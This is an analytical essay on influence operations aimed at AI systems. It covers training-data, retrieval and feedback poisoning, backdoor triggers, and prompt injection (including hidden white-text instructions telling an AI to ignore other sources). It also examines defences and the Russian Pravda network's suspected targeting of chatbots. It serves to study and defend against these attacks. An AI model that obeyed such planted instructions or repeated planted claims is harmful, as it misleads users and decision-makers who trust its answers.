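# Influence operations aimed at AI systems: poisoned data, manipulated search and retrieval, and defence

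## How information reaches an AI system and where it can be corrupted

An influence operation is a coordinated effort, usually with its origin hidden, to change what an audience believes or does. Propagandists have mostly aimed these operations at people, but now that many people ask chatbots questions, some also target the chatbots. They try to corrupt the text a chatbot learns from, the web pages it looks up, or the ratings its developer uses to adjust it. If they succeed, the chatbot repeats their version of events to users who never see the original material.

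The audience is very large. OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which warns that weekly and monthly counts do not compare directly. (Neither count shows how many of those users ask about wars or elections.)

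A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts which word is likely to come next. The predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Outside information can change the model's answers through the text developers train it on, the documents the system fetches when a user asks something, and later adjustments based on users' feedback.

An invented case shows how differently these routes work. A shell hits a market in a front-line town. Each army blames the other, and investigators cannot reach the site for weeks. The attacking side's propagandists publish an article on a website that imitates a local newspaper. The article states as fact that the defenders shelled their own people. Later, a user asks a chatbot who shelled the market.

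### Training on a corpus

Developers first assemble a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue and the standard reference on attacks on AI systems, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The developers clean and deduplicate the text, then train the model to predict each next token, adjusting its weights slightly as they go. They then do a much smaller round of training on examples of good answers.

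Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering data so that a model behaves as the attacker wants after training on it. The propagandists may only need to publish the market article where crawlers will find it. A more targeted method exploits the fact that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy a domain on that list and replace the page. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers supply a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, for each item so that downloaders can detect the change. This check would not catch the market article, which was false when it was first published.

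A model whose training data predates the shelling contains no trace of the article, so any effect on answers has to begin with a later model, perhaps months afterwards. Even then, one article among trillions of tokens may well have no visible effect, and it would take experiments to find out how many copies an attacker needs.

If the article does shift the model's answers, the shift is hard to undo. Deleting the web page would not change the model's weights. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, notes in its July 2026 edition that poisoned behaviour may persist after the data is no longer accessible. People who want their personal details removed from a model face the same difficulty. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that a model may keep giving out a phone number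 after its owner has taken it off the web.

Only someone who controls the weights can correct the model, and that is usually the developer. In their discussion of privacy, Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways of removing data. Exact removal means retraining the model from scratch or from a saved earlier state. Approximate removal means adjusting the weights to cancel the influence of particular records, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee that the influence is gone. A developer who noticed the problem would more likely train the model further to handle the question properly, which might hide the effect without removing it. If the developer has released the weights for download, copies already downloaded will not change.

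Sources disagree, sometimes within one document, about how real the danger is for the chatbots people use. The executive summary of *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but the chapter on training pipelines says that attacks on the successive training stages "remain largely theoretical in deployed LLMs". The two statements are compatible only if the summary is about machine learning in general, where researchers have documented poisoning since the 2000s, for example in spam filters. For large language models, the chapter's wording is the safer guide.

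### Retrieval at the moment of the question

A model trained before a shelling can still answer questions about it if the system searches first. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents that match the user's question, adds their text to the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them, without changing the model's weights.

Retrieval poisoning means planting or promoting documents so that a system finds them and repeats them. In *AI Manipulation*, a summary of work he led at the think tank Demos, Miller (2026) stresses that it works on the live web "without touching the model at all". For the market article to succeed, a crawler has to index it, which is easy, the ranking has to put it among the few documents that reach the model, and the model has to rely on it more than on the others. The propagandists can improve its ranking with techniques from generative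 engine optimisation (GEO), the business of writing and placing web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve and cite it. Miller counts more than 50 GEO companies. In the first days after the shelling, there may also be hardly any reliable reporting for the article to compete with, a situation that researchers call a data void.

Unlike in training, the article could influence an answer as soon as a search engine picks it up, and it stops doing so once the search no longer returns it. Many more people can also intervene. The web host can delete the page, the search company can drop it from the index, and the company that runs the chatbot can block the whole domain. That company may not have built the model. Sadeddine and colleagues distinguish the "developer" of a model from the "provider" who offers it to the public. A provider that controls the search step can remove bad sources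 from it without the developer's help. If the system searches an organisation's own files instead of the open web, whoever administers those files can delete the article. Users also have some defence if the answer includes a link and they open it.

Deleting an article from one website achieves little if the propagandists have put it on forty. A crawler may also have saved the page to an archive before it was taken down. The takedown then stops AI systems from retrieving the page, but the archived copy can still enter a training corpus a year later.

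### Adjustment from feedback

Developers also use people's judgements to adjust a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which ones they would prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Paid annotators make many of the comparisons, and companies can also use ordinary users' ratings and conversations.

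Feedback poisoning means submitting dishonest ratings, conversations or labels so that this adjustment goes wrong. The market article does not even have to be online. An operator with a few hundred accounts could paste it into conversations, ask who shelled the market, and give a thumbs-up whenever the answer blames the defenders. An annotator in the operator's pay could do the same from inside, with fewer ratings and presumably more weight behind each. (The case people usually cite is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users quickly redirected in 2016.)

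Dishonest ratings have no effect until the developer uses them to update the model. Their influence then becomes part of the weights and lasts through that version of the model and probably any version built on it. Only the developer can remove it. This should be easier than purging a corpus, because the developer can discard the suspect ratings and repeat the update from an earlier saved state, provided that someone kept that state and a record of which ratings were used.

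MITRE classifies manipulated feedback as training data poisoning, which accurately describes the mechanism. A separate name is still useful because the attacker needs an account or a job that lets them submit feedback, rather than the website a corpus poisoner needs, and defenders have to look in a different place.

### Propaganda by AI, prompt injection and evasion

Much of the writing on AI and propaganda is about operators who use a language model to write posts, invent personas or fake video for a human audience, rather than operators who target the AI itself. Hershkovitz adds that ordinary propaganda works only on people who consume it, whereas poisoning can reach someone through a search result or an analyst's software long after the manipulation. Operators can easily combine the two, and may have used a language model to write the market article.

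Prompt injection resembles retrieval poisoning, and people often confuse the two. In prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction and relies on the model following it. For example, an article might contain white text on a white background ordering any AI that processes the page to ignore all other sources. This can work because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it may treat a sentence on a web page as a command. In retrieval poisoning, an article openly states something false and the model summarises it, as it was built to do. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not catch the false claim.

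Reference works define "poisoning" differently. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attacks on training, and their discussion of indirect prompt injection covers attackers who control web pages that a system will fetch. MITRE's entry for "RAG poisoning" covers both false information and malicious instructions. A claim that a chatbot "has been poisoned" therefore leaves it unclear whether the model's weights changed.

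Evasion disguises what an AI system is shown, without changing the model or its sources. Researchers have altered images so that a vision system classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A tank crew could use evasion by painting a pattern on its turret that makes a drone's software classify the tank as a lorry. If someone instead slipped mislabelled photographs of tanks into the software's training set, that would be data poisoning, and the software might misidentify every tank of that type, painted or not.

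### What attackers want and the access they need

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by what the attacker can access, which may be the training data, outside resources that the system will read, the model itself, or only the box where users type. The possible aims in the market case are as follows.

| Aim | Result in the market case | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Spread a claim | The chatbot blames the defenders | Pages the system will fetch, text in the training data, or accounts whose ratings count |
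| Favour a party | The chatbot gives one army the benefit of the doubt on many questions | The same, across many topics |
| Degrade the system | Answers about the war become too unreliable to use | Enough training data or fetched pages to spoil answers broadly |
| Plant a trigger | Answers look normal until a chosen phrase appears | Training data or the weights, plus some way for the phrase to reach the model |

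In belief manipulation, an attacker poisons a model's training to spread a claim or favour a party. The effect shows in ordinary answers, without any trigger in the input, so anyone who asks the right question can notice it. A backdoor is much harder to find because its behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that behaves normally.

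According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the older literature on classifiers that require the attacker to control both the training data and the later input. An attacker targeting a chatbot may not need to control the input, because if the trigger is the name of the town, ordinary users will type it themselves.

An attacker would need a break-in or an insider to reach the weights of a commercial chatbot, but can also publish a tampered model for others to download and build on. Researchers have found backdoors that survived further training by the new owner. The other kinds of access require only publishing a web page or opening an account. That ease is a large part of why security analysts worry about these attacks, and it also makes the number of attempts a poor measure of success.

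### Four questions to ask of any case

Claims about manipulated AI tend to slide from one kind of evidence to another. Four questions keep them apart.

1. Was there an attempt?
2. Did the material get in?
3. Did the output change?
4. Was anyone harmed?

An attempt to influence an AI system requires intent. If the propagandists wrote the market article for human readers and a crawler happened to copy it, they ran an influence operation, but not one aimed at an AI system. Outsiders have difficulty establishing intent without leaked plans or some telling feature of the websites, and this is a problem in assessing the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of sites.

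It is fairly easy to check whether an AI system retrieved a particular article, because the answer often lists its sources. Checking whether the article was used in training is hard. An investigator can search for it in Common Crawl, but developers filter what they take from the archive and, as Sadeddine and colleagues note, do not usually share full details of the corpus. Finding the article in the archive therefore shows only that it could have been used for training.

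The clearest way to show that planted material changed a chatbot's output is to put the same question to the same system with and without that material. A mention of the accusation against the defenders is not enough evidence, since a good answer might report it and say who made it. Even a plainly wrong answer does not prove that the planted article caused it, because the model could have picked up the same claim from a respectable newspaper quoting the army's spokesman, or simply made a mistake. Outsiders can run the comparison on retrieval and on small models that they train themselves. They cannot run it on a commercial model's training, so the evidence there stays indirect.

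MITRE's catalogue grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. The July 2026 edition lists training data poisoning as realized and RAG poisoning only as demonstrated. These grades apply to techniques, not to individual operations, and the entry for training data poisoning covers every kind of AI from image classifiers to chatbots. A grade therefore does not show whether a particular operation changed a particular chatbot's answers.

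Harm is the least studied of the four. It requires that someone read the altered answer, believed it or acted on it, and ended up worse off or made someone else worse off. Examples would be a journalist who repeats the false account of the market or an officer who plans around it. An audit in which researchers type the questions and collect the answers cannot detect either case.

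## The information-warfare framing

Some security researchers describe attacks on the information that AI systems use as warfare, and the word has practical consequences. If the people behind the false market article are fighting a war, defenders should expect an opponent who studies their filters and adapts, and governments have a reason to involve the military and intelligence agencies. Search engines can probably deal with the article if it is closer to spam.

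*Securing AIML Systems in the Age of Information Warfare*, by the security researcher Susanna Cox, was an early attempt to build a defence on the information-warfare framing ("AIML" stands for artificial intelligence and machine learning). Cox published it in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her bibliography ranges from studies of Russian trolls on Twitter to experiments on data poisoning. According to an MLSecOps Podcast episode on the paper, Cox is also a former political operative, which may explain why she treats propaganda and system security as one problem.

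### What armed forces mean by the term

Information warfare broadly means using information, and attacking an opponent's information and the systems that process it, to gain an advantage in conflict. Official usage varies by country.

In its 1998 joint doctrine, the US military defined information warfare as information operations during a crisis or conflict, aimed at a specific adversary. It dropped the term from joint doctrine in 2006 and kept "information operations". The 2006 definition covers efforts to influence, disrupt, corrupt or usurp an adversary's "human and automated decision making", which would include poisoning a military AI system. (The 2012 edition, in force when Cox wrote, refers only to "decision-making".)

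Russia's Ministry of Defence uses a much wider definition. In a 2011 paper on the armed forces' activities in the information space, it described information war as a confrontation between states that includes damaging information systems, undermining political and social systems, and psychologically manipulating a population on a mass scale. This definition covers both hacking and propaganda and does not require armed conflict.

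Chinese military writers tend to use "information warfare" for the struggle to control networks and the electromagnetic spectrum. The People's Liberation Army handles persuasion largely under the "three warfares" (public opinion, psychological and legal warfare), which entered its political work regulations in 2003. A campaign to make a foreign chatbot repeat propaganda would involve both information warfare and the three warfares.

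The newer term "cognitive warfare" makes the vocabulary even more confusing. In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) complain that the term "remains inconsistently defined" and that other writers treat cognitive operations as merely a subset of information operations. One definition, reported in a Small Wars Journal summary of a paper on the subject, limits cognitive attacks to operations that target human minds. Under that definition, poisoning a chatbot counts as a cognitive attack only because people read its answers.

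### The OODA loop

Cox's model of conflict comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied how fighter pilots make decisions. A pilot observes another aircraft, orients by working out what it is and what it is doing, decides on a manoeuvre and acts. The other pilot responds, so the first has to observe again. Boyd called this the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. It later influenced the "network-centric warfare" of the 1990s, in which Western forces linked sensors and weapons to speed up decisions, according to *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research institute HCSS.

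A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that Boyd cared more about orientation, the ability to drop outdated assumptions and form better ones under pressure, than about speed. Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* also plays down speed, on the grounds that the best decision depends on what the opponent decides. Both differ from the common reading of the loop, in which the faster side wins by "getting inside" the opponent's loop, or acting before the opponent has made sense of the previous move. If orientation matters most, an attacker may gain more by giving an opponent a false picture than by moving quickly.

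In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) apply the loop to AI agents, which are models that use tools repeatedly to carry out a task. They find openings for an attacker at every step.

| Step | Fighter pilot | Attack on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Sees another aircraft | A sticker fools a camera, or a web page carries hidden instructions |
| Orient | Works out what the aircraft is doing | Poisoned training data or a manipulated context gives the agent a false picture |
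| Decide | Chooses a manoeuvre | Malicious further training makes the agent prefer bad sources |
| Act | Turns the aircraft | The attacker hijacks the agent's tools or alters its output |

Retrieval poisoning roughly corrupts what the agent observes, and a better page can correct the mistake the next time it retrieves information. Poisoned training data affects how the agent interprets everything it observes afterwards.

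Suppose a brigade has just arrived in the town from the market case, which has a river on its eastern side. For a year, the attackers have used fake local newspapers, forum posts and encyclopaedia edits to spread a story that floods weakened the main bridge so badly that it can't carry anything heavier than a car. The brigade's planning software includes a language model whose training data included that story.

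A drone films tanks gathering near the bridge. The film is accurate, so the observe step has worked. The software then estimates what the tanks will do. Its training makes an attack over the bridge look very unlikely, so it rates the column as a decoy and predicts a crossing at a ford to the north. The commander reads a summary that recommends defending the ford. The summary does not mention the bridge's supposed weakness, so the commander has no reason to question it. The commander adopts the software's false orientation and sends the anti-tank company north, and the tanks cross the bridge.

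An engineer sent to inspect the bridge would have shown within an hour that the story was false. More drones would not have helped, because the film was not the problem. A faster staff would only have sent the company to the wrong place sooner. Raghavan and Schneier similarly argue that speed is irrelevant for agents once the adversary controls the sensors.

Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that AI cannot reliably supplement, let alone replace, human understanding of the strategic environment. The brigade relied on its software for that understanding, but a human analyst might have done no better after reading the same doctored encyclopaedia. The example also assumes that the story influenced the model enough to outweigh a film of massing tanks, and it would take an experiment to show that a real system would behave this way.

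### Cox's threat models

In *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024), slides for a November meetup, Cox applies the loop to both the attacker ("Red") and the defender ("Blue"), and describes this as game-theoretic modelling of information warfare. Each side gathers information, filters it, decides and acts. AI changes the contest because Red can use it to get through these steps faster, and because access to Blue's data and feedback shortens Red's loop further, so Blue may struggle to keep up.

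This fits retrieval and feedback well. A propagandist can publish an article, ask the chatbot about the market the next day, and rewrite the article if the answer has not changed. It fits pretraining badly, because the propagandist may have to wait months for a new model before learning anything. Raghavan and Schneier describe almost the opposite danger, in which a patient attacker poisons training data and exploits it years later.

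Cox's other tool is a boolean path model, in which each condition for a successful attack is either true or false. Red must have access to the system, know enough to attack it, have the resources and capability to carry the attack out, and create repercussions for the defender's mission. All of these have to hold:

success = access AND knowledge AND capability AND repercussions

A defender needs to block only one of the four conditions to stop an attack. As an invented example, if Red has a 90% chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the ones before, its chance of meeting all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If Blue cuts one of those chances to 10%, the total drops to about 7%. For Red, an attack is worth making only if the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost.

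In the market case, however, access is very easy to get, and a chatbot that searches the web cannot close that route without losing its usefulness. Knowledge is also easy to get because, as Cox notes, attackers can learn how a model behaves by asking it questions. The defender of a public chatbot therefore has to work on the other two links, by making it harder for planted articles to rank highly or ensuring that nobody relies on a single answer. An army that controls its own training data can also restrict access, so the framework is more useful to it.

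Cox gives another reason for starting with a list of threats in the GlobalDots interview *AI Red Teaming Isn't Enough*. She says the set of inputs that can make a model fail is too large to search. Testers who send thousands of prompts to a chatbot and block the ones that work have therefore shown very little about its security. She would have them first decide which attacks matter for that system and then test for those. Her point about the size of the search is persuasive, but a threat list also has gaps, and random testing sometimes finds an attack that nobody thought to list.

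The 2022 paper also adapts cyber-resiliency metrics, which measure how well a system keeps working under attack. Cox probably drew on *Measuring Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency* (2020), a RAND report by Snyder, Mayer and colleagues that is listed in her bibliography. It offers a way to score how well a US Air Force mission or system would perform in a cyber-contested environment. The report's metrics cover the working level, where staff counter an adversary's operations, and the institution as a whole. For a chatbot, a working-level metric could be the number of hours it takes to restore a clean version of the model. An institutional metric could be whether anyone on duty has the authority to restore it.

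### Her defensive architecture

Companies that run machine learning at scale repeatedly collect data and train, test, release, monitor and retrain their models. Engineers call managing this cycle MLOps. Cox's architecture adds security to the cycle, a practice known as MLSecOps, instead of leaving security to a final inspection. Her abstract lists systems for operationalised security, for auditing, and for detecting data threats and information warfare.

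She explains the thinking in slides for a 2024 security conference, also titled *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI*. Since nobody can prevent every incident, the aim is resilience. Teams should know where their data comes from, how it moves through the system and who governs it, and should monitor data and outputs continuously. With the market article, that could mean recording the website when the crawler collects the text, and noticing that forty new sites published the same story in one week. If the model's answers about the town changed after retraining, the team could go back to an earlier version, as Cox advises when she recommends planning for a return to "trusted states".

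Detecting information warfare is the most ambitious part of the design. Cox points out that data can also degrade through changes in the population it describes, or through "concept drift", when the relationships a model has learned stop holding. A sudden wave of articles blaming the defenders could be a coordinated campaign or ordinary news coverage of a real discovery by investigators. A monitor can flag the wave, but someone then has to find out which it is. The abstract reports no trial of the design, so it gives no measured rate of detection or false alarms.

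Cox told GlobalDots that hers was the first paper on AI security operations and contained the first architecture for them. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, has since published its own reference architecture for MLSecOps, which extends established methods for securing software to machine learning. Cox also borrowed from aerospace in a proposal that she summarises in her *MLSecOps Reference Repository* (2023). Developers would assign each AI component a design assurance level, with stricter requirements where a failure could do more damage.

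### The INSS three-layer model

In his memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz wants to give soldiers and engineers a common language. He combines the military's tactical, operational and strategic levels with the layers engineers use to organise software to form a "three-story building".

The bottom layer is data, which covers how information enters the system, who checks it and where it came from. The middle layer is the algorithm, which covers training methods and the model's parameters. The top layer is the application, where people read the output and act on it. In the bridge example, the planted stories enter at the data layer, training turns them into a tendency in the model, and the damage appears at the application layer when the commander moves the company. Hershkovitz concentrates on data because he thinks security officials overlook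 it.

Hershkovitz's building metaphor explains well how a tampered encyclopaedia entry could eventually affect a battle, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. He puts corrupted datasets and compromised retrieval channels on the same floor, although the effects of a bad dataset are far harder to undo than those of a bad web page. His top floor also includes deepfakes and automated propaganda, which propagandists can produce with an AI that nobody has tampered with.

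Hershkovitz argues that poisoning, unlike ordinary propaganda, can reach people who never see the planted material. This holds for the brigade commander, who never read anything about floods, but less so for users of a chatbot that links to its sources. Older propaganda also reached people second-hand, for example when a newspaper repeated a planted story, but software can now pass the story on without an editor choosing to print it. Hershkovitz adds that the attacker does not have to persuade the user directly. The user still has to believe the answer, though, so the attacker depends on people's trust in the chatbot instead of their trust in the fake newspaper.

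Hershkovitz's more worrying observation is that analysts and AI systems both draw on Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets. An analyst who checks the software's claim about the bridge against the doctored encyclopaedia will find that they agree, and may mistake this for independent confirmation.

### Whether "warfare" is the right word

The argument for the information-warfare framing assumes that AI systems inform decisions that matter in a conflict, that outsiders can alter the information those systems use, that some do so to gain an advantage in the conflict, and that these alterations can change what people decide. If all of this is true, the attacks meet the broad definition of information warfare, and defenders should plan for a determined opponent as well as for accidents and noise.

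Hardly anyone disputes that armies and intelligence agencies use AI. The premise is weaker for public chatbots, because the number of people who use them is poor evidence of how many rely on them for decisions about a war. As for altering the information, Raghavan and Schneier argue that agents have to read untrusted sources to be useful, so developers cannot remove the exposure without losing much of the benefit. That is true of any system that searches the open web, but not of one that reads only files its owner has checked.

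Intent remains the hardest premise for outsiders to establish. The market article, for example, might come from a website that publishes anything that brings in advertising money. Motive makes little difference to someone designing a defence, because a rule against using text of unknown origin works equally well whatever the publisher wanted. Cox's four conditions accordingly include nothing about motive. But an official who wants to accuse a foreign state of information warfare has to show what the operators intended.

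Marketers use many of the same techniques. A hotel chain that publishes dozens of flattering articles so that chatbots will recommend it is doing roughly what propagandists do, though nobody calls that war. Hershkovitz counts link farms and manipulated search rankings among the forerunners of data poisoning, and says their objective was similar. The usual reply is that purpose makes the difference, which seems correct as a definition. But because the techniques overlap, search companies' long experience with spam is directly useful, and officials who think only in military terms might overlook it. The war framing does draw attention to persistence. A hotel chain will stop when its campaign no longer pays, whereas a state may run one at a loss for years and save its best techniques for a crisis.

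The language of war can also make the effects sound larger than the evidence supports. Raghavan and Schneier write that one poisoned piece of training data "can affect millions of downstream applications", but their essay is about what could happen and cites no experiment to support the figure. Hershkovitz recalls that strategists in the 1990s promised "information dominance" while engineers argued about what the technology could do, and he sees the same gap in today's talk about AI. Yet he writes that poisoned training data leaves an organisation with "a compromised worldview", a few lines after conceding that such attacks remain largely theoretical in deployed language models.

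Defenders of the framing can answer that armies prepare for attacks before anyone has proved that they work, and that a failed attack is still an attack. This is a strong argument for a system that helps choose military targets, because people could die while others wait for proof. It justifies precautions, but it doesn't show that propagandists have changed what chatbots tell the public. Overstating the propagandists' success may lead people to distrust accurate answers from chatbots. It also lets an operator whose articles changed nothing show alarming headlines to a sponsor and ask for more money.

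## The Pravda network and the Social Design Agency plans

The usual example of a real operation against chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Investigators have documented its output in detail but can only infer whom the operator wants to reach. Leaked planning papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that works for the Kremlin, explicitly describe influencing AI systems, but outsiders have found much less of what the company built.

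### Sites, sources and operator

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites in three groups. The oldest group has 147 sites, which the operator began creating in 2013 for readers in Russian and Ukrainian towns. Much of their content is harmless local news about sport, festivals and official events. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operator added 41 sites for Ukrainian towns, some close to the front line. The third group, the five Pravda sites proper, started publishing in June 2023, one each in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

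None of these sites produces original reporting. Software copies posts from Russian news agencies, official websites and pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram, and translates them where necessary, often badly. In one French article, the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, became "The Column". The operator's main editorial decision is which sources to copy for each country. *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, examines 25 of the Telegram channels behind the Spanish sites. It reports that one channel with about 25,000 subscribers accounted for more than 9,000 posts on Pravda in roughly half a year.

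In the second part of its report, VIGINUM traces the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Archived copies of early sites show TigerWeb's logo and an email address belonging to its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko, who worked for a technology company under the Russian-installed regional government in 2015 and 2016. VIGINUM also noticed technical similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but could not confirm a connection. It hypothesises that TigerWeb is a contractor for an unidentified client. The EU imposed sanctions on Shevchenko in July 2025, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

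### Output and readership

By early 2025 the network had grown to 97 sites at 182 web addresses, according to *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation. The new sites covered much of Africa and Asia, and some focused on a language, an international organisation or a head of state instead of a country. A Syrian site appeared shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

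The often repeated figure of 3.6 million articles a year comes from the same report. Its researchers picked ten sites at random, counted the articles each published in 48 hours, and found an average of 213.4. Across 97 sites, that is about 20,700 articles every two days, or nearly 3.8 million a year. The report gives 20,273 for two days, which is the result for 95 sites. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, while the median site published about 55. The sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the American Sunlight Project thinks the true total is higher.

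The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst count articles directly. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* puts the total at more than 3.7 million, with France and Germany the most heavily covered countries. This is a running total, so it does not confirm the yearly estimate.

Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, later analysed the German site alone. According to Centrum.cz, she found that it had published over 800,000 articles in three years, but only about 100 a day in June 2026. The three-year total averages about 730 a day, so if both figures are right, the site has slowed sharply. Telegram channels made up 80% of its sources, including Russian state media channels and others with names like "Lame Duck" and "the Chancellor's Daddy".

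The Pravda network has a small audience. VIGINUM found that the five original Pravda sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. According to the American Sunlight Project, the US site had only 955 visits in December 2024, lasting an average of 29 seconds. Of the 67 Telegram channels linked from the network's homepages, half had eight subscribers or fewer. The 12 working accounts on X averaged about 24 followers each and all followed one another.

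### Whether the network is aimed at machines

The American Sunlight Project considers three motives for the network and accepts that the operator may have more than one. The operator may want to saturate the internet so that more people see the claims. It may want people to see the same claim on several sites and so find it more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Or it may want language models to absorb the material. The organisation calls this "LLM grooming", meaning the mass publication of narratives online to change what language models produce.

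The American Sunlight Project's argument for LLM grooming starts from the fact that the Pravda sites publish an enormous amount but have very few readers. The sites are also unpleasant to use, with no search function, overlapping pictures and videos, and homepages that sometimes do not scroll. Russian state media know how to build an attractive website and have spent heavily to win human audiences elsewhere. An operator who publishes for two years with few readers, and does not try to get more, presumably has another audience in mind. Crawlers are a plausible audience because a broken layout does not deter them. The project also notes that the operator began the Pravda sites in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

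The timing is weak evidence, because the operator was mass-producing news sites long before ChatGPT. VIGINUM found that TigerWeb registered 25 sites on one day in December 2013 and 30 within a few minutes in November 2018. Most of the 41 sites for Ukrainian towns also predate ChatGPT. In 2023 the network began addressing Western countries, but the war explains that at least as well as the arrival of chatbots.

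A serious rival explanation is that the network aims to rank highly in search results. TigerWeb sells search promotion as one of its main services and claims to lift sites to the top of Google and the Russian search engine Yandex. VIGINUM tested the French site and found that it did not rank highly for general searches such as "France Ukraine", but came first in Google for "leader palestine syndicate". A site with hundreds of thousands of articles will match many such rare queries. An attempt to raise search rankings would explain the volume and duplication of the articles, and even content aimed at crawlers, since search engines use crawlers too. It would not explain the lack of visitors, unless the attempt failed.

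The operator may also be paid by volume, though nobody has published a contract or a price per article. A contractor who has to report new sites and articles to a client would have good reason to produce both and little reason to fix the scrolling. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) mentions an online review in which a client of TigerWeb says he ordered a news aggregator for Crimea. But the reviewer posted as crimea-news, the name of a site that Shevchenko apparently ran before he founded TigerWeb, so the client may have been Shevchenko himself.

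Automation alone could produce much the same pattern, without any plan to target AI. Once the copying and translation software works, another site costs very little, and the operator may not care how it looks. Some of the network's web addresses seem to be mistakes the software made while adding English versions. The site for Basque speakers carried nothing specific to the Basque Country when the American Sunlight Project checked it. These signs of neglect are not evidence that the operator designed the sites for machines.

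There are some signs that the operators want human readers as well. They now ask visitors to the German site to follow its channel on the messaging app Max, as Aksyonova reports for the Ukrainian outlet Detector Media. VIGINUM found 304 automated accounts on X sharing links to Pravda articles. The US site promptly covered the January 2025 air crash in Washington, which was the subject of 20 of 100 articles in one sample. An operator interested only in machines would have little use for a Telegram channel, though this evidence doesn't rule out machines as a second audience.

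The network is also poorly suited to getting into training data. Developers deduplicate their text, so the same article on forty sites may count about as much as one, though translations would be harder to catch. The American Sunlight Project concedes in a footnote that it does not know how thoroughly developers remove duplicates. It also counts the network's use of material from CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation that writes articles with language models, as evidence of LLM grooming, but copying AI-written text does not show that the operator wants to influence AI models.

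John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, told a local conference that diverse information "influences the training and the future AI", The Decoder reports. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) says he is reputed to have invented one of Russia's most effective disinformation campaigns. His remark shows that at least one prominent propagandist thinks about training data. Dougan does not run TigerWeb, but the EK StratCom Centre, a group of exiled Russian researchers, suspects he had some part in the Pravda network's influence on AI systems, according to Centrum.cz.

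Investigators have become more confident over time. The American Sunlight Project wrote in 2025 that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which is about Pravda pages in Common Crawl, calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain models. The pages' presence in Common Crawl is weak evidence of the operator's intent, because the crawl also collects pages whose owners have never thought about AI.

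The evidence makes it likely that the operator wants software to find the pages, but it does not establish which software. Someone trying to climb Google's rankings in 2023 would have built much the same network as someone trying to influence a chatbot, and chatbots that search the web now benefit both. "Almost certainly" therefore seems too strong for the claim that the operator intends to alter AI training. An internal document, or a change to the sites that helps only AI crawlers, would be much better evidence.

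### Links on Wikipedia and X

The network's material has reached sites with far larger audiences than its own. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, written with CheckFirst in March 2025, reports that 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages contained 1,907 links to 162 of the network's websites. The Russian edition had 922 of the links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together nearly four-fifths of the total. English had 133, French 28 and German 19.

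DFRLab describes the pattern as strategic and coordinated, but its figures are also consistent with ordinary editing. Most of the links lead to crimea-news, and many of the rest lead to the network's other early sites. VIGINUM found that these older sites carry a lot of local news, so an editor looking for a source on a regional election in Russia could easily have cited one without knowing who ran it. Many of the Ukrainian articles document Russian military losses, which a Kremlin propagandist would be unlikely to publicise. To show coordination, investigators would need to examine who added the links and whether the same accounts added many of them.

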